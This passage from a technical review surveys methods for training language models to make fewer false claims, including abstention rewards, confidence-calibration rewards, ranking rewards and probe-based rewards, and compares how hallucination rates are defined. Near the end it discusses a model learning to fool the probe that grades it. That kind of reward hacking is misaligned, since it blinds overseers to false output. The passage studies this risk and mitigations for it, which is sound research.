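An abstention also earns 1, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing. By the threshold formula, with *k* = 0 and *a* = 1, the model should answer only if it is certain. In practice it does not abstain on everything, because training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The model can keep that penalty small by changing only its wrong answers. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short and uninformative answers. In this method, the penalty largely determines how cautious the model becomes.

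| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The score dropped sharply under the VeriScore reward, which here had no preference part. This fits the side effects that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found.

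On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had changed its factual knowledge little.

These figures imply that the trained model kept about 87% of its right answers and withheld 66% of its wrong ones, if its answers were the same in both tests. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87 under the bell-curve assumption. The same calculation for GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, gives about 0.80. Both are well above chance, but the original model abstained too rarely on PopQA to estimate how well it ranked its answers there. The paper's main results include no AUROC for either model and no comparison at equal coverage.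 The original model may have been able to rank its answers just as well, in which case the reward only taught it to withhold the ones it ranked low.

The model also dropped claims selectively in long answers. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have left about four correct ones.

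A later test of both rewards on Qwen3-8B was much less favorable. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) measured VeriScore's F1, which combines accuracy with coverage, and reported 65.6 for the original model, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. The coverage part of F1 doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because F1 should also have risen if the model kept nearly all its correct claims and dropped most of the false ones. The two studies used different evaluation methods, and their training may also have differed. In the later test, both rewards helped Llama 3.1 8B, raising its F1 from 61.5 to about 68.

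### Keeping to what the model knows

A model that learns to write fewer false claims may also leave out true ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by rewarding a model for expressing more of what its base model already knows. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, after some filtering, become a checklist for that question. During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist:

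recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision reward = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

If an answer correctly states six of the ten facts on a checklist, contradicts one and leaves out three, its recall reward is 0.60 and its precision reward is 0.86. A small model that the researchers trained on the supported and refuted claims scores claims outside the checklist, so the program doesn't need to search for evidence during training.

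Li and colleagues report that their method achieved the best balance of precision and recall on four benchmarks, while rewards based on FActScore raised precision but lowered recall. This shows that a model can become more accurate without saying less. However, precision and recall measure the answers the model writes, not how well it would rank true claims above false ones in a given set.

*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to measuring that. It trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write a final answer based on the reliable steps. The researchers set the marks in the training data by checking the claims in each step with VeriScore. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to match the marks, which raised the average share of supported claims in a sample from 68% to 80%. The model learns from these examples through ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward.

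F1 rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain on whole questions lowered its F1 to 30.2, because refusing to write a biography withholds the facts the model does know. When the researchers changed "unreliable" marks to "reliable", the model wrote longer answers.

This paper reports that, on two benchmarks, the marks separated accurate steps from inaccurate ones with a clearly higher AUROC than the original model achieved when asked to judge its reasoning. But asking a model for a verdict can be a weak baseline. Gorbett and Jana found that it did barely better than chance on most of their tests. So some of the gain may come from drawing out information that the original model had but didn't use in its verdicts.

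### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Several methods reward accurate confidence, and Wei and colleagues list the formulas for three. The table shows the reward each one gives a model for stating 90% confidence and for giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence.

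| Method | Reward | Right at 90% | Wrong at 90% | Wrong at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | *C* − (*s* − *C*)² | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0 |
| SaySelf | 1 − 2(*C* − *s*)² | 0.98 | −0.62 | 1 |
| Rewarding Doubt | *C* ln *s* + (1 − *C*) ln(1 − *s*) | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 |

Under all three formulas, a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating exactly *p*. Under RLCR, that expected reward is *p*², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. The other two formulas, taken alone, give the same reward for a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence as for a certainly right answer with full confidence, so they need something else to make the model try to answer correctly.

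Since honest confidence is the best policy under these rewards, they should improve calibration, but a well-calibrated model may still discriminate poorly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore reward the ranking directly. Their program pools the answers to several questions, sorts them by stated confidence and gives each one a weight. With *N* answers, the weight of the answer ranked *r*, counting up from the least confident, is

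weight = 1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1)

The model gains the weight as a reward if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the model loses over eight times as much for a mistake in its most confident answer as for one in its least confident.

Suppose two of the four answers are right. If they are the two most confident, the rewards add up to 2.33. If they rank first and third, the total is 1.33 and the AUROC is 0.75. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the total, just as it doesn't change the loss that Montgomery and colleagues used for their verifier. The model can therefore increase its total reward only by ranking its answers better or getting more of them right.

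Luo and colleagues report better results than with RLCR or a reward for correctness alone, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. They measure the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every level of coverage. This measure compares models at equal coverage, so random abstention could not produce the improvement. But a model that makes fewer mistakes also scores better, so the measure doesn't isolate discrimination. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a model with 10% errors scores about 0.10 and one with 50% errors scores about 0.50 (lower is better), although both have an AUROC of 0.5.

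### Using a probe as the judge

Checking claims with a large model and a search engine is expensive, so researchers at the company Goodfire used probes instead. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained small classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Their system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
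2. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the error, and their score becomes part of the reward. The model's original version also judges whether the text is readable and on topic.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

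The complete system reduced the rate of false claims by 58% with best-of-32 sampling, in which the model writes 32 versions of each correction and the probes help choose one. Only 10 of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 come from the retractions and corrections themselves, and 35 come from their effect on the rest of the answer, because the model makes fewer errors after a correction. With the same probes and corrections, the original model reduced the rate by roughly 31%, so about half of the improvement required no reinforcement learning.

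The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10-point reduction doesn't come from saying less. But the paper doesn't test whether the trained model ranks true and false claims better than the original. In the full system, it is mostly the probes that distinguish true claims from false ones. The probe that identifies false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false claims.

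The probes were also much better than the model at identifying good corrections. When the original model wrote 256 versions of each correction, using the probes to select one gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using the model's own grades. As in other studies of probes, the model's activations contained information that it didn't use when grading its own work.

Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe could teach it to fool the probe. Training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector and the training. Prasad and colleagues reduce the risk of evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can change the text that the copy reads, but not how the copy represents that text. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probe scores highly. However, Gemini graded the corrections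 separately, and the share it judged successful rose during training, so evasion was not the main effect here. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change this.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Developers often report the effect of such training on deployed models as a hallucination rate, but the term has several meanings. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, while Chen, Asai and colleagues use it for the share of claims in long answers that are incorrect.

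AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model doesn't get right and measures the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. HalluHard tests multi-turn conversations, requiring models to cite sources and counting the claims those sources don't support.

Changing the definition can reverse how models rank. Wei and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on four sets of factual questions. The table shows the average results, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

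| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 81% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 58% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with TruthRL | 50.9% | 21.0% | 43% | 71% |

GPT-5 and the untrained Llama model have nearly the same hallucination rate by the first definition, but GPT-5's is far higher by the definition AA-Omniscience uses. GPT-5 answered many more questions correctly, so the questions it didn't get right are a smaller and probably harder group, and it seldom abstained on them.

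Random abstention improves both rates. In the 100-question example, it lowers the first from 50% to 30% and the second from 100% to 43%. A lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore good evidence that a model abstains more often when it would otherwise be wrong, but not that it has become better at telling which of its answers are wrong.
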